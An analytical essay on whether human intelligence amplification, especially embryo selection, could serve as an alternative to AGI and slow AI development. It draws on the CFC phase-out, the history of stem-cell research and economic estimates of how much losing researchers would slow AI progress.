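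Benson-Tilsen replied that he wasn't confident either way, but that the promise of abundance seemed to him one of the main positive reasons people give for AGI, leaving aside the race between developers. He said they believe humanity lacks the brainpower to solve its most pressing problems, such as cancer and ageing. He conceded that a single company asked to stop can always answer that someone else will build AGI anyway. A global ban would remove that excuse, and he expects people to object instead that AI might cure cancer. He wants to be able to answer that humanity can have "all that good stuff on a pretty good timeline" without the danger.

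The commenter was explaining why companies build AGI, while Benson-Tilsen was thinking about what everyone else would say if governments tried to stop them. Both can be right. But his reply concedes a lot, because it claims only that an alternative would make a ban easier to defend, and no longer that it would change AI developers' minds. It also assumes strong HIA, because a weak method would never deliver all of AGI's promised benefits.

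That fits his later guess, in the *FAQ* on reprogenetics, that HIA would probably do little to reduce the motive for building AGI. A commenter there suggested another way it might reduce that motive. Some people want AGI because they fear that falling birth rates will cause economic decline. If reprogenetics made having children less risky, more people might have them, which would weaken that reason for AGI. Benson-Tilsen thought this plausible but probably minor, and admitted that he did not feel well informed about the reasons people give themselves for building AGI. Another commenter doubted it would work at all, since low birth rates also have causes such as housing costs and competition for a fixed number of prestigious jobs.

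### A few points as a sign of more

A gain of a few IQ points would not produce abundance by itself. Suppose that one birth in forty worldwide followed IVF, as in the United States, and that all of those families selected embryos, raising their children's IQs by 5 points. Once the children grew up, about 7% more people would have an IQ of 160 or more. Amodei puts the rate of major discoveries in biology at about one a year. If people with such IQs make those discoveries, and discoveries rise in proportion to their number, biology would gain one extra discovery every 14 years, while Amodei expects AI to add at least nine a year.

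A weak method would therefore have to persuade people by suggesting that stronger ones might follow. AI companies benefit from the same kind of inference, because people who have watched each model improve on the last easily believe that the next will be better still. Amodei points out that AI models struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years before he wrote, and that some of the strongest engineers he knows now have AI do almost all their coding.

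Embryo selection offers no such series of improvements. Choosing from more embryos soon adds little, and the stronger versions Benson-Tilsen has in mind require stem-cell techniques still in development. A proven gain of 5 points would show that parents can choose embryos for intelligence, which some people doubt. It would be much weaker evidence that a gain of 50 points is possible or safe. A drug that added 5 points would be even weaker evidence, because there would be little reason to expect the next drug to add 5 more.

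Meanwhile, AI has produced results that have made the news. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, proved a conjecture that Paul Erdős and two colleagues had posed in 1966. A mathematician who had worked on the conjecture for many years was surprised that the proof did not use the approach that all work on the subject had taken since 1935.

The record is less clear in biology, which matters more for cures. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes, won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. Amodei calls it a proof of principle, though from a narrow tool in a narrow field. He also reports a common complaint that AI can analyse biological data better but cannot produce more of it or improve its quality. He expects future systems to overcome this by designing and directing experiments themselves.

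Even so, a small average gain among young children would look unimpressive beside the proof of a conjecture that had stood for 60 years, and the comparison makes it easier to believe AI companies when they promise more. But by Benson-Tilsen's definition, nobody has built AGI yet. If he is right, AI that falls short of AGI can already solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, and the companies' opponents can fairly ask why anyone needs to build something more dangerous. More limited AI may be the most obvious alternative to AGI.

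### Tool AI as a rival

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, makes this case in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He wants to keep developers from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. They could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of those properties. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, is extremely capable but can only play the board game Go. A system that combined two of the properties would need much heavier safeguards. If it acted on its own, its makers would have to estimate how likely it was to fail and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields.

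Aguirre argues that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI. He thinks existing biologists and doctors would do much more with better tools, so medicine does not need a million digital geniuses. He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that people who wait can still have the benefits of AGI later, while people who rush might lose everything. This is true of humanity as a whole, but patients who die in the meantime would not get those benefits.

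Tool AI is a stronger alternative to AGI than a weak HIA method in most respects. It exists, it helps people who are alive today, and AI companies could sell it instead of AGI. Its main weakness is that developers could gradually turn it into AGI, which can't happen with embryo selection. Companies already sell general-purpose models that carry out long tasks on their own, so governments would have to set the boundary between tool AI and AGI very close to existing products, and developers would have a strong incentive to cross it.

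People could combine a modest rise in intelligence with Tool AI, since somewhat smarter scientists would presumably make better use of good tools. But anyone telling voters that they can have cures without AGI could already point to Tool AI, and a few IQ points would add little to that argument.

### Whether an alternative would make a ban easier

In his reply to the commenter, Benson-Tilsen assumes that the hope of cures makes people reluctant to accept a ban. Yet in *HIA and X-risk part 1* he writes that most people do not want anyone to work on AGI capabilities. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also sees a public backlash against building AI, though he thinks it is unfocused and that much of it concerns things that are not real problems, such as datacentre water use.

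Disliking AI in general is very different from supporting a ban, though. Some of these people might hesitate if they had to choose between a ban and a cancer cure, and a visible alternative could help keep their support. People in much of Asia are also more enthusiastic about AI than people in Europe and North America. A global ban would need support where people are most hopeful about AI, and it would be hard to win people over with embryo selection in countries where few families can afford IVF.

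Public opinion may not be the main obstacle to slowing AI. Amodei says public concern about AI has not yet changed policy. He calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because if one company stopped, others would build the technology nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. AI could also earn trillions of dollars a year, which makes it "such a glittering prize" that governments struggle to pass even simple rules.

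Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion, although he supports limits on chip exports and some regulation. Altman and Pachocki are more open to slowing down, and want an international organisation that could help slow the most advanced AI development when safety requires it. But they too warn that commercial and national competition is hard to escape. Other ways to cure disease would not remove these obstacles. For example, a government that wants AGI for its military would not give it up because embryo selection works.

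A weak method could still help a little politically. Politicians who backed a ban on AGI would be accused of condemning sick people to death, and they could answer better if they could point to another source of progress. The method would also give people something useful to do during a pause. Both benefits matter most if a ban is already achievable.

### The precedent of CFCs

Substitutes have helped governments give up a profitable technology before. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in spray cans, fridges, foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and they later agreed to phase them out.

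Spray can manufacturers could already replace CFCs with other gases or a simple pump when the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, nine years before the treaty. For fridges and air conditioners, regulation came before substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for replacements in the late 1970s but gave up around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986, during the treaty negotiations, the company said it could have replacements ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

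Replacements came quickly once governments had signed the treaty. In January 1988, four months after the signing, the telephone company AT&T announced that a citrus-based solvent could replace a CFC for cleaning circuit boards. Commercial production of the main replacement for fridges and car air conditioning began around 1990. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives the treaty much of the credit. Its expert panels brought together engineers from the industries that used CFCs, and as these engineers found replacements, governments could tighten the limits.

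The history gives Benson-Tilsen some support. In 1986 nobody was selling a finished replacement for the CFCs in fridges, but a credible forecast of one still helped the negotiations. However, the forecast came from DuPont, which would make the replacement, and the new chemical would do the same job as the old one. DuPont could also expect to profit from the change, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that the expected profit helps to explain why DuPont came to support regulation.

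HIA has none of these advantages. A few extra IQ points would not do the job of AGI, AI companies would not sell them, and a company like Anthropic has no other business to rely on. Tool AI is a closer match for the chemicals that replaced CFCs. If AI followed the same pattern as CFCs, a ban on AGI would do more to attract investment in HIA than HIA would do to bring about a ban.

### Backlash

An alternative to AGI also has to appeal to people, and a public wary of AI may like embryo selection for intelligence no better. Many people find it repellent because it reminds them of eugenics, the movement that tried to improve populations by controlling who had children. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and Nazi Germany went on from forced sterilisation to mass murder. Benson-Tilsen thinks people exaggerate the taboo, but even he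 roughly estimates that about 70% of the public opposes using reprogenetics to raise intelligence and 30% supports it.

One critic under TsviBT's post said that reopening the subject damages the effective altruism movement's work in poorer countries and drives away people from groups that eugenicists persecuted. A commenter under the *FAQ* saw the old eugenics repeating itself, with inflated promises, weak science and an appeal to prejudice. Another reader compared embryo selection to genetically modified crops, which many people still reject although the evidence mostly shows that they are safe.

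In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that a bitter fight over enhancement could use up the attention and political will needed to stop AGI. Countries might quarrel over enhancement and fail to agree on AI. People who missed out on enhancement might lose faith in their own future and care less about protecting it. The essay collects every argument against HIA he can think of, including some he does not believe.

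A weak method would probably be less controversial than a strong one, but it could still divide the people who want AI to slow down. The Catholic Church warned about the dangers of AI in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) and condemned IVF in *Donum Vitae* (1987). Catholics who follow both teachings might support a ban on AGI, but not if the ban's backers presented embryo selection as the alternative.

Benson-Tilsen answers the charge of eugenics by insisting on voluntary use and open access. He describes eugenics as an ideology in which someone in power decides which traits are good, whereas he wants parents to make their own choices. He opposes paying particular kinds of people to have children or not to. He would like professional rules against pressuring parents, perhaps enforced by an outside auditor, and research to make genetic scores work equally well for every ancestry. He also wants the technology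 to be cheap, legal and safe, and a liberal and diverse democracy to develop it first. He argues that reserving HIA for a chosen few would be wrong and unworkable, because other people would have good reason to object.

A commenter on the forum objected that voters or dictators, not Benson-Tilsen, will decide how to use the technology once it exists, and that people who see another group as genetically inferior have usually treated that group badly. Benson-Tilsen accepted that he could not just write a list of permitted uses, and said this was why society needs to work out its position early. He was less worried about a new underclass, because the children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from everyone else. That seems right for a gain of only 5 points.

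His reply answers the moral objection better than the political one. He describes how he would like embryo selection to work, but opponents can point to how it works now, with high prices and scores that are most accurate for people of European ancestry. He also wants to keep the public case for reprogenetics separate from his worries about AI. He fears that if people came to see enhanced children as a benefit to humanity, governments could use that to justify pressuring parents. He is open about his own motive, but he would promote the technology as a way for parents to give their children healthy and happy lives. The reader he was talking to agreed that this would be far more persuasive. But people who think of reprogenetics as a health service for families are unlikely to see it as an alternative to AGI.

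Most of these problems apply only to methods that involve embryos. A safe pill that gave adults 5 extra IQ points would still raise questions about fairness and about employers who expect their staff to take it. But adults could decide for themselves and stop if they changed their minds, and few people would call it eugenics. If anyone could find such a pill, it would be a much better way than embryo selection to win support for raising human intelligence.

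## Whether researchers and money would leave AI, and how much that would slow it

Even a pill that everyone admired would slow AI only if it changed what people did. The most direct way would be for researchers and investors to leave AI for HIA. Whether they would depends on why they are in AI, and on whether anyone in HIA could use and pay for their skills.

### Why people work on AI

Benson-Tilsen supposes that many AI researchers mainly want money or status. Working on HIA would be a poor choice for them. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and nobody in embryo selection offers anything like that. Working on HIA would also do little for a person's status as long as the public associates it with eugenics.

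Curiosity is a more promising motive. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he kept working on AI when he expected governments to misuse it. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He had taken up neural networks to understand the brain, and similar people might want to study why some brains think better than others. But an AI researcher can often test an idea within days, while Benson-Tilsen, in his *FAQ*, expects each experiment on making adults smarter to take at least months, and more likely years.

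Other researchers believe that AI will do a great deal of good. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would make them more hopeful. The survey did not cover their reasons for choosing a job, but someone who expects AI to turn out well does not need a safer route to the same cures. The argument for displacement works best for people who went into AI for the cures and have since become frightened of it.

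Some people in AI have become frightened, but those who lose faith in one AI company tend to join another or start one, which weakens the argument that researchers would leave the field. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in the same month and founded another company to build superintelligence. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, but he was 75 and did not start a new line of research.

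### The cost of changing fields

AI researchers who moved to HIA would also have to learn a different science. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), Benson-Tilsen lists the fields that matter most for stronger embryo-based methods: the chemical marks that control genes in eggs and sperm, chromosome engineering, handling tiny volumes of liquid, cell engineering, and statistical genetics. An AI researcher could be useful fairly quickly in statistical genetics, where the work is largely fitting models to very large data sets. But Benson-Tilsen thinks the genetic data are probably good enough already and that the remaining work is in stem-cell biology, so AI researchers would be best suited to the part of the work that least needs them.

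A few kinds of work on raising human intelligence are a better match for AI researchers' skills. Brain implants need people who can decode noisy signals. Benson-Tilsen also wants tests that can detect real gains in intelligence, and AI researchers face a similar problem when a model improves on a benchmark without getting better at the underlying skill. Some people do move between the fields. Amodei trained as a biophysicist and Hassabis took a doctorate in neuroscience, though both moved from studying brains to AI. AI researchers who move into biology often keep building AI there. After Meta disbanded a team that had trained large models on proteins, the team's leaders founded EvolutionaryScale to train larger ones.

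The best evidence on what it takes to redirect scientists comes from biomedicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants propose their own topics, but it also invites applications on topics it chooses. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these invitations to estimate how much extra money a scientist needs before taking up a less familiar subject. Myers measured familiarity by comparing the wording of each invitation with the scientist's earlier publications. Even a small change of direction took substantial funding.

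According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, illustrated a shift of this kind with a scientist who stops developing a vaccine for one virus and starts on another, using the same laboratory animal and approach. ACSH's summary puts the premium at about 65%, and the published paper's abstract gives no figure, so the exact price is uncertain.

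Money also mattered much less than familiarity. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's plain-language account of the study, reports that the scientists who responded to an invitation were those in the top percentile of similarity to it. Being in that percentile had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. According to ACSH, many who changed direction returned to their old interests when the grant ran out.

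If scientists need that large a premium to start studying a new virus, a language-model specialist would need a good deal more to start growing human egg cells in a dish. The comparison is inexact, because Myers studied scientists whose laboratories, staff and reputations were all tied to a topic, while a software engineer can resign with a month's notice. Those scientists were also competing for grants that most of them would not win, so part of the premium compensated them for that risk. The comparison fits best for well-known theorists and heads of research groups, and worst for recent graduates, who have little to give up. If a weak method of HIA drew anyone away from AI, it would probably be students who had not yet chosen a field.

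### Who has moved so far

The best-documented move is Benson-Tilsen's, from alignment research to HIA. In the *FAQ*, he wishes he had switched sooner "rather than bashing my head against the AGI alignment problem".

His leaving did not slow AI down, because he had not been speeding it up. This is probably not a coincidence, since the people most likely to respond to an alternative to AGI already think AGI is deadly, and they are far more common in alignment research than in the teams that train new models. Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, who founded the embryo-editing company Bootstrap Bio, linked this fear to raising human intelligence in a 2023 essay. They wrote that everyone's life depended on whether a few hundred engineers and mathematicians could work out how to control the machines, and they wanted to make more people capable of that work.

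So the first researchers to leave for HIA could easily come from AI safety. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen asks whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on HIA. The numbers are round and he used them to show how neglected HIA is, but they give an idea of the proportions. If 60 people left safety research for HIA, safety would lose 2% of its workforce and HIA would grow twentyfold, while the pace of AI development would stay the same.

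Benson-Tilsen would not count this as much of a loss, since he thinks alignment is too hard for people today to solve in time. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult but feasible should see it as a loss. Many of those who join HIA will come from outside AI. An embryo-selection company, for example, mostly needs geneticists, embryologists and genetic counsellors, who would otherwise have worked in medicine.

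### Who pays for HIA

HIA could not currently employ many AI researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has given much of its money to AI safety, planned to award $2 million to $4 million in 2026 for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". Benson-Tilsen, one of the advisers who recommend grants but do not have the final say, writes that he is not very interested in projects that could at best raise intelligence slightly, though he would consider one with a fair chance of a small but real gain. Researchers working on weak methods therefore cannot count on getting much of even this money.

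Companies have raised more. Preventive, which studies embryo editing, started in 2025 with $30 million, and Nucleus Genomics raised $3.5 million in an early round. Both describe their purpose largely in terms of disease. Denecke told Mother Jones that Bootstrap Bio, which openly hoped to raise intelligence, closed for lack of funding. Benson-Tilsen's organisation, the Berkeley Genomics Project, received about $106,500 in the donations listed on his profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects. Of that, $75,000 came from a single gift.

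Mother Jones also cites a market-research firm's far higher figure for investment in genetic-optimisation startups, $36.5 billion in 2024. That figure is very hard to reconcile with companies that raise tens of millions of dollars at most, and the firm may have counted a much wider market.

AI spending is far larger. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI datacentres in its 2025 financial year. At that rate, all of Preventive's funding would cover a little over three hours of spending, and the SFF round less than half an hour. If investors moved $1 billion from AI to HIA, it would transform HIA, but AI would lose the equivalent of little more than 1% of Microsoft's planned datacentre spending for that year.

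It is also doubtful that the money would come out of AI, because the two fields share backers. According to Mother Jones, investors in genetic optimisation who are also heavily invested in AI include Altman, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, Brian Armstrong (co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase) and Vitalik Buterin (founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum). Altman and his husband backed Preventive, as did Armstrong. The charitable money is also linked to AI, since Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of SFF's funds, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

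Brain implants, which could one day become a form of HIA, follow the same pattern. Elon Musk's Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025, many times more than any embryo company, while Musk was building up an AI company. Altman co-founded a rival, Merge Labs, and OpenAI invested in it.

These people do not seem to regard HIA as a reason to stop. Altman wrote in 2017 that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to happen, and that people might either give way to digital intelligence or merge with it. An investor with that view can fund all three and do well if any succeeds. Much of the money for HIA also comes from fortunes made in technology, so HIA might lose some of its donors if AI companies lost much of their value.

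### What happened to embryonic stem cells

Stem cell research offers a test of whether a promising alternative draws researchers away from a controversial technology. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any tissue in the body, which makes them valuable for research and possible treatments. Many people object to the work because scientists have to destroy human embryos to obtain the cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto reprogrammed ordinary mouse cells into a similar state, and in 2007 two groups did the same with human cells. *Framing pluripotency* (2011) recounts how people presented these induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells, as a possible ethical alternative to embryonic cells.

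iPS cells were a strong substitute for embryonic stem cells. They did much the same job, researchers could make them with fairly simple techniques, and American scientists who used them avoided the federal restrictions on embryonic cells. If a good alternative draws people out of a field, embryonic stem cell research should have shrunk.

Research using human embryonic stem cells grew even as more researchers took up iPS cells. *Democracy Derived?* (Scott, McCormick and colleagues, 2011) examined 2,086 papers that used human embryonic stem cells, iPS cells or both. The share using iPS cells rose from 5.1% in 2008 to 28.0% in 2010, but 100 of the 161 papers that used iPS cells in 2010 also used embryonic cells. The paper's counts imply that the number of papers using embryonic cells, with or without iPS cells, rose from about 280 in 2008 to about 510 in 2010.

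Scott and colleagues also found that, among senior authors in 2008 and 2009, 55 had published papers with both embryonic stem cells and iPS cells, and only 14 had used iPS cells alone. Established embryonic stem cell laboratories had added the new method to their existing work. They still needed embryonic cells to judge how closely iPS cells resembled them. One researcher called H9, a widely used embryonic line, "the standard."

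Later counts show a slow shift toward iPS cells. Kobold, Guhr and colleagues (2015), in *Human Embryonic and Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Research Trends*, reviewed about 3,400 papers from 2008 to 2013 and found that research on both kinds of cell had expanded. Guhr, Kobold and colleagues (2018), in *Recent Trends in Research with Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, found that research using only iPS cells had overtaken embryonic research by 2015, although embryonic research still grew slightly. Kobold, Bultjer and colleagues (2023), in *History and current status of clinical studies using human pluripotent stem cells*, found that most clinical studies begun since 2018 had used iPS cells, but embryonic cells still accounted for about half of all 109 studies in their database.

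The whole field was expanding in these years. *Standardization of Cell Culture Conditions and Routine Genomic Screening* counts 1,187 publications on human pluripotent stem cells in 2007 and 4,130 in 2021. None of these counts can rule out that embryonic research would have grown even faster without iPS cells. Most likely, iPS cells took most of the new growth without displacing existing embryonic research, which fits the earlier point about students. A similar effect in AI would somewhat slow the growth of the workforce, but only if HIA were nearly as good a substitute for AI research as iPS cells were for embryonic ones, and it is a much worse substitute.

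iPS cells may have had more effect on politics. In January 2026 NIH (2026) asked the public whether iPS cells and other methods could replace embryonic cells in the research that still depends on them. NIH also stopped approving new embryonic lines for federally funded research while it considered the answers. The International Society for Stem Cell Research objected in April that the pause could disrupt clinical work on major diseases, as reported in Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026). So a government did use an alternative as grounds for restricting the original, but only about 20 years after the alternative appeared, when it already worked well.

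### How much a loss of researchers would slow AI

Suppose, generously, that HIA did draw away 5% of the people who do capabilities research. A simple formula gives an idea of the effect:

rate of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^0.4

The exponent of 0.4 is an assumption for illustration. It is below 1 because research also needs computing power and researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. With 5% fewer researchers, progress is about 2% slower (0.95^0.4 ≈ 0.98). Work that would have taken two years takes about 15 days longer, and twenty years of work takes about five months longer.

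A 2% slowdown in the improvement of AI methods would be small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.55 per year. A 2% slowdown would reduce that yearly factor to about 2.50. Companies also improve AI systems by training them with more computing power, which the departure of some researchers would not directly change, so overall progress would slow by less than 2%.

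A loss of 5% is probably far too high as well. If 10,000 people worldwide do this kind of research, 5% is 500. Paying each of them $300,000 a year, which many would consider a severe pay cut, would cost $150 million a year. The SFF round could pay about 7 to 13 of them at that salary. A loss of 0.5% is easier to imagine, and would delay AI by a day and a half over two years, or about two weeks over twenty.

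### How well computing power replaces researchers

The exponent of 0.4 could be badly wrong, mainly because nobody knows how well computing power can replace researchers. AI researchers use computing power to run experiments. A company with fewer researchers might compensate by running more experiments, or it might have nobody who knows which ones to run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power and staff can replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. A value above 1 means that one input replaces the other fairly easily, and a value near 0 means that research needs the two in fixed proportions.

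Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory answers. When they counted research computing in the ordinary way, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that computing power replaces people well. But as AI models grow, an experiment at close to full size needs more computing. When they instead counted how many of these experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra experiments cannot make up for missing people at all.

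The data cannot show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had to assume that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing, a ratio one press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Their headcounts included sales and office staff. They advise caution about both results.

The choice of σ hardly matters if few staff leave. If people account for 40% of research effort, losing 5% of them slows progress by 2.0% when σ is 2.58 and by 2.3% when σ is 0.1. It matters more if many leave, since losing half the researchers would slow progress by 22% with the higher σ and by 45% with the lower one.

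If computing power replaces people well, people also matter less as it becomes more plentiful. A tenfold rise in computing power per researcher would lower the exponent from 0.4 to about 0.14. A company could also spend the departing researchers' salaries on computing, which would cancel nearly all of the slowdown. If research instead needs people and experiments in fixed proportions, the effect of losing researchers depends on which of the two is in short supply. The table gives the effect of losing 5% of researchers in each case.

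| Exponent | When it would apply | Slowdown | Delay over 2 years | Delay over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Experiments are scarce, and some researchers are waiting for computing time | None | None | None |
| 0.14 | Computing replaces people well, and each researcher has ten times as much | 0.7% | 5 days | 1.7 months |
| 0.4 | The starting assumption | 2.0% | 15 days | 5 months |
| 1 | Researchers are scarce, and computing cannot replace them | 5.0% | 38 days | 13 months |

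Even in the last row, the delay is just over a month in two years. The estimated delay varies severalfold with the assumptions about computing, but a 5% loss does not cause a large slowdown under any of them.

### How much of the research AI does

AI systems now do part of the work, which makes each human researcher less important. If AI supplied half the research labour and could do any of the tasks, losing 5% of the people would remove only 2.5% of the labour. The delays in the starting case would then halve, to about a week over two years and about two and a half months over twenty years.

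No one outside the companies knows what proportion of technical advances AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the biggest unknowns and ask the companies to publish the figure. Whitfill and Wu mention one example of AI's contribution, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose algorithmic improvements cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues made an indirect estimate by asking how much each gain in the capability of AI models raises the productivity of AI research. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For AI progress to keep accelerating with no more people or computing power, each one-point gain on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since AI coding agents came into use, based on how much faster engineers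 say AI makes them. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

At 9%, losing some human researchers would still slow AI progress. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon. After that, losing human researchers would slow progress less and less, so displacement may work only for a short period, while people still do a large part of the research.

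Halving the delay assumes that AI can take over whatever the departing people did, which may be too simple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that plenty of one task cannot make up for a lack of another. If AI writes all the code but people still have to decide which experiments are worth running, research can go only as fast as they decide. Losing 5% of those people would slow research by more than the halved figures. In the same model, though, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as the technology improves. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

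### Why the race might carry on unchanged

All these calculations assume that nobody replaces the people who leave, but AI companies would certainly try. A company that normally increased its research staff by 30% a year could make up a 5% loss in about ten weeks. It could raise pay and recruit from universities, other parts of the software industry and abroad. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself about his life's work with the usual excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

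If one company slowed down because its staff had become enthusiastic about HIA, its rivals would take its customers and hire whoever was left. People who worry about AGI are more likely to work at the companies that talk most about safety, so those companies would probably lose the most staff and less cautious ones would gain ground. The race might then continue at almost the same pace, with more reckless companies in the lead.

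Replacing the researchers who leave should remove most of the 2% slowdown but leave a little of it for at least a few years. When one company hires from another, the total number of researchers stays the same. Only newcomers can replace someone who has left the field, and few newcomers have experience of the largest training runs. If the next applicants had been just as good, a company with billions to spend would presumably have hired them already.

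### What could make departures matter more

The formula counts all researchers equally, but AI companies value some far more than others. In 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with the startup Character.AI, largely to bring back Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the 5% who left had been doing 30% of the useful work, progress would be about 13% slower under the same exponent. Work that would have taken two years would take nearly four months longer, and work that would have taken twenty years would take about three years longer.

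A few departures could have a noticeable effect if the most productive researchers left, but there is little reason to expect a weak method to draw them away. They have the most to lose by leaving and would get the largest offers to stay. Researchers who do open-ended theory might be easier to attract than those who run large training projects, since theorists need less equipment and have often changed subjects before. Benson-Tilsen would particularly welcome their leaving, since they are the hardest to regulate.

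Professional norms could have a wider effect than individual researchers leaving. Biologists have a norm against editing embryos that will become children. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done so, colleagues around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. According to Mother Jones, Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and China all prohibit the practice. The norm has survived competition between countries for years, though several startups are now challenging it. However, laws almost everywhere supported it, and almost nobody was making money from the practice.

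An example from AI is less encouraging. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but Palantir took over much of the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

A visible alternative might make a norm against building AGI easier to sustain, since people refuse work more readily when they have respectable work to do instead. But AI researchers who want to cure diseases without building AGI can already join a drug-discovery company, where they would use their existing skills and be paid well.

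## How it could speed up strong enhancement or AI research instead

Even if a weak method drew nobody out of AI, it could still change a lot. Parents or patients would pay for it, investors would notice the sales, and some users, now slightly smarter, would go to work at AI companies. In the same caveat that mentions the slowdown, Benson-Tilsen says a visible success would attract interest in HIA and so bring strong methods sooner. This effect is more plausible than the slowdown, because it only requires people who already favour enhancement to do more to advance it.

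### From weak methods to strong ones

Embryo selection is the clearest case of a modest method that could speed up strong enhancement. Nucleus Genomics has analysed thousands of embryos, according to Mother Jones, and some investors already have more ambitious ideas. Brian Armstrong, the Coinbase co-founder, has described a future clinic that would make thousands of eggs from a client's blood or skin cells, fertilise them, let the client pick an embryo, edit its DNA and grow it in an artificial womb. He calls this the "Gattaca stack", after a 1997 film about a society that sorts people by their genes.

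The largest gains would probably come from repeating selection. Parents today choose once, and choosing among 1,000 embryos instead of ten would only roughly double the gain. If scientists could turn an embryo's cells into new eggs and sperm, they could cross the best embryos, select among the offspring, and repeat this for several generations in the laboratory before any child was born. Each round would shuffle the genetic variants into new combinations, so the gains could add up over generations.

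*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren Millidge, 2025) lists five requirements for large-scale enhancement: eggs and sperm grown from ordinary cells, artificial wombs, cheap and reliable embryo sequencing, very large genetic studies, and editing many places in a genome at once. Millidge considers sequencing the closest to ready. Today's customers pay for it, and they also give companies a reason to improve their genetic scores. Their money does much less to advance the harder technologies. Scientists have grown eggs from ordinary cells in mice but not yet in humans, and Millidge knows of no animal that has developed from fertilisation to birth in an artificial womb.

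A successful weak method would also produce data on whether the scores work, because children born through selection could be tested. The results would help to convince outsiders but would hardly improve the scores, which depend on studies of hundreds of thousands of people. Benson-Tilsen thinks the genetic data are probably good enough already, but Millidge thinks small samples and poor measurement of traits still limit the studies. If Millidge is right, a popular weak method would do more to speed up strong enhancement, because somebody would have a commercial reason to pay for better data.

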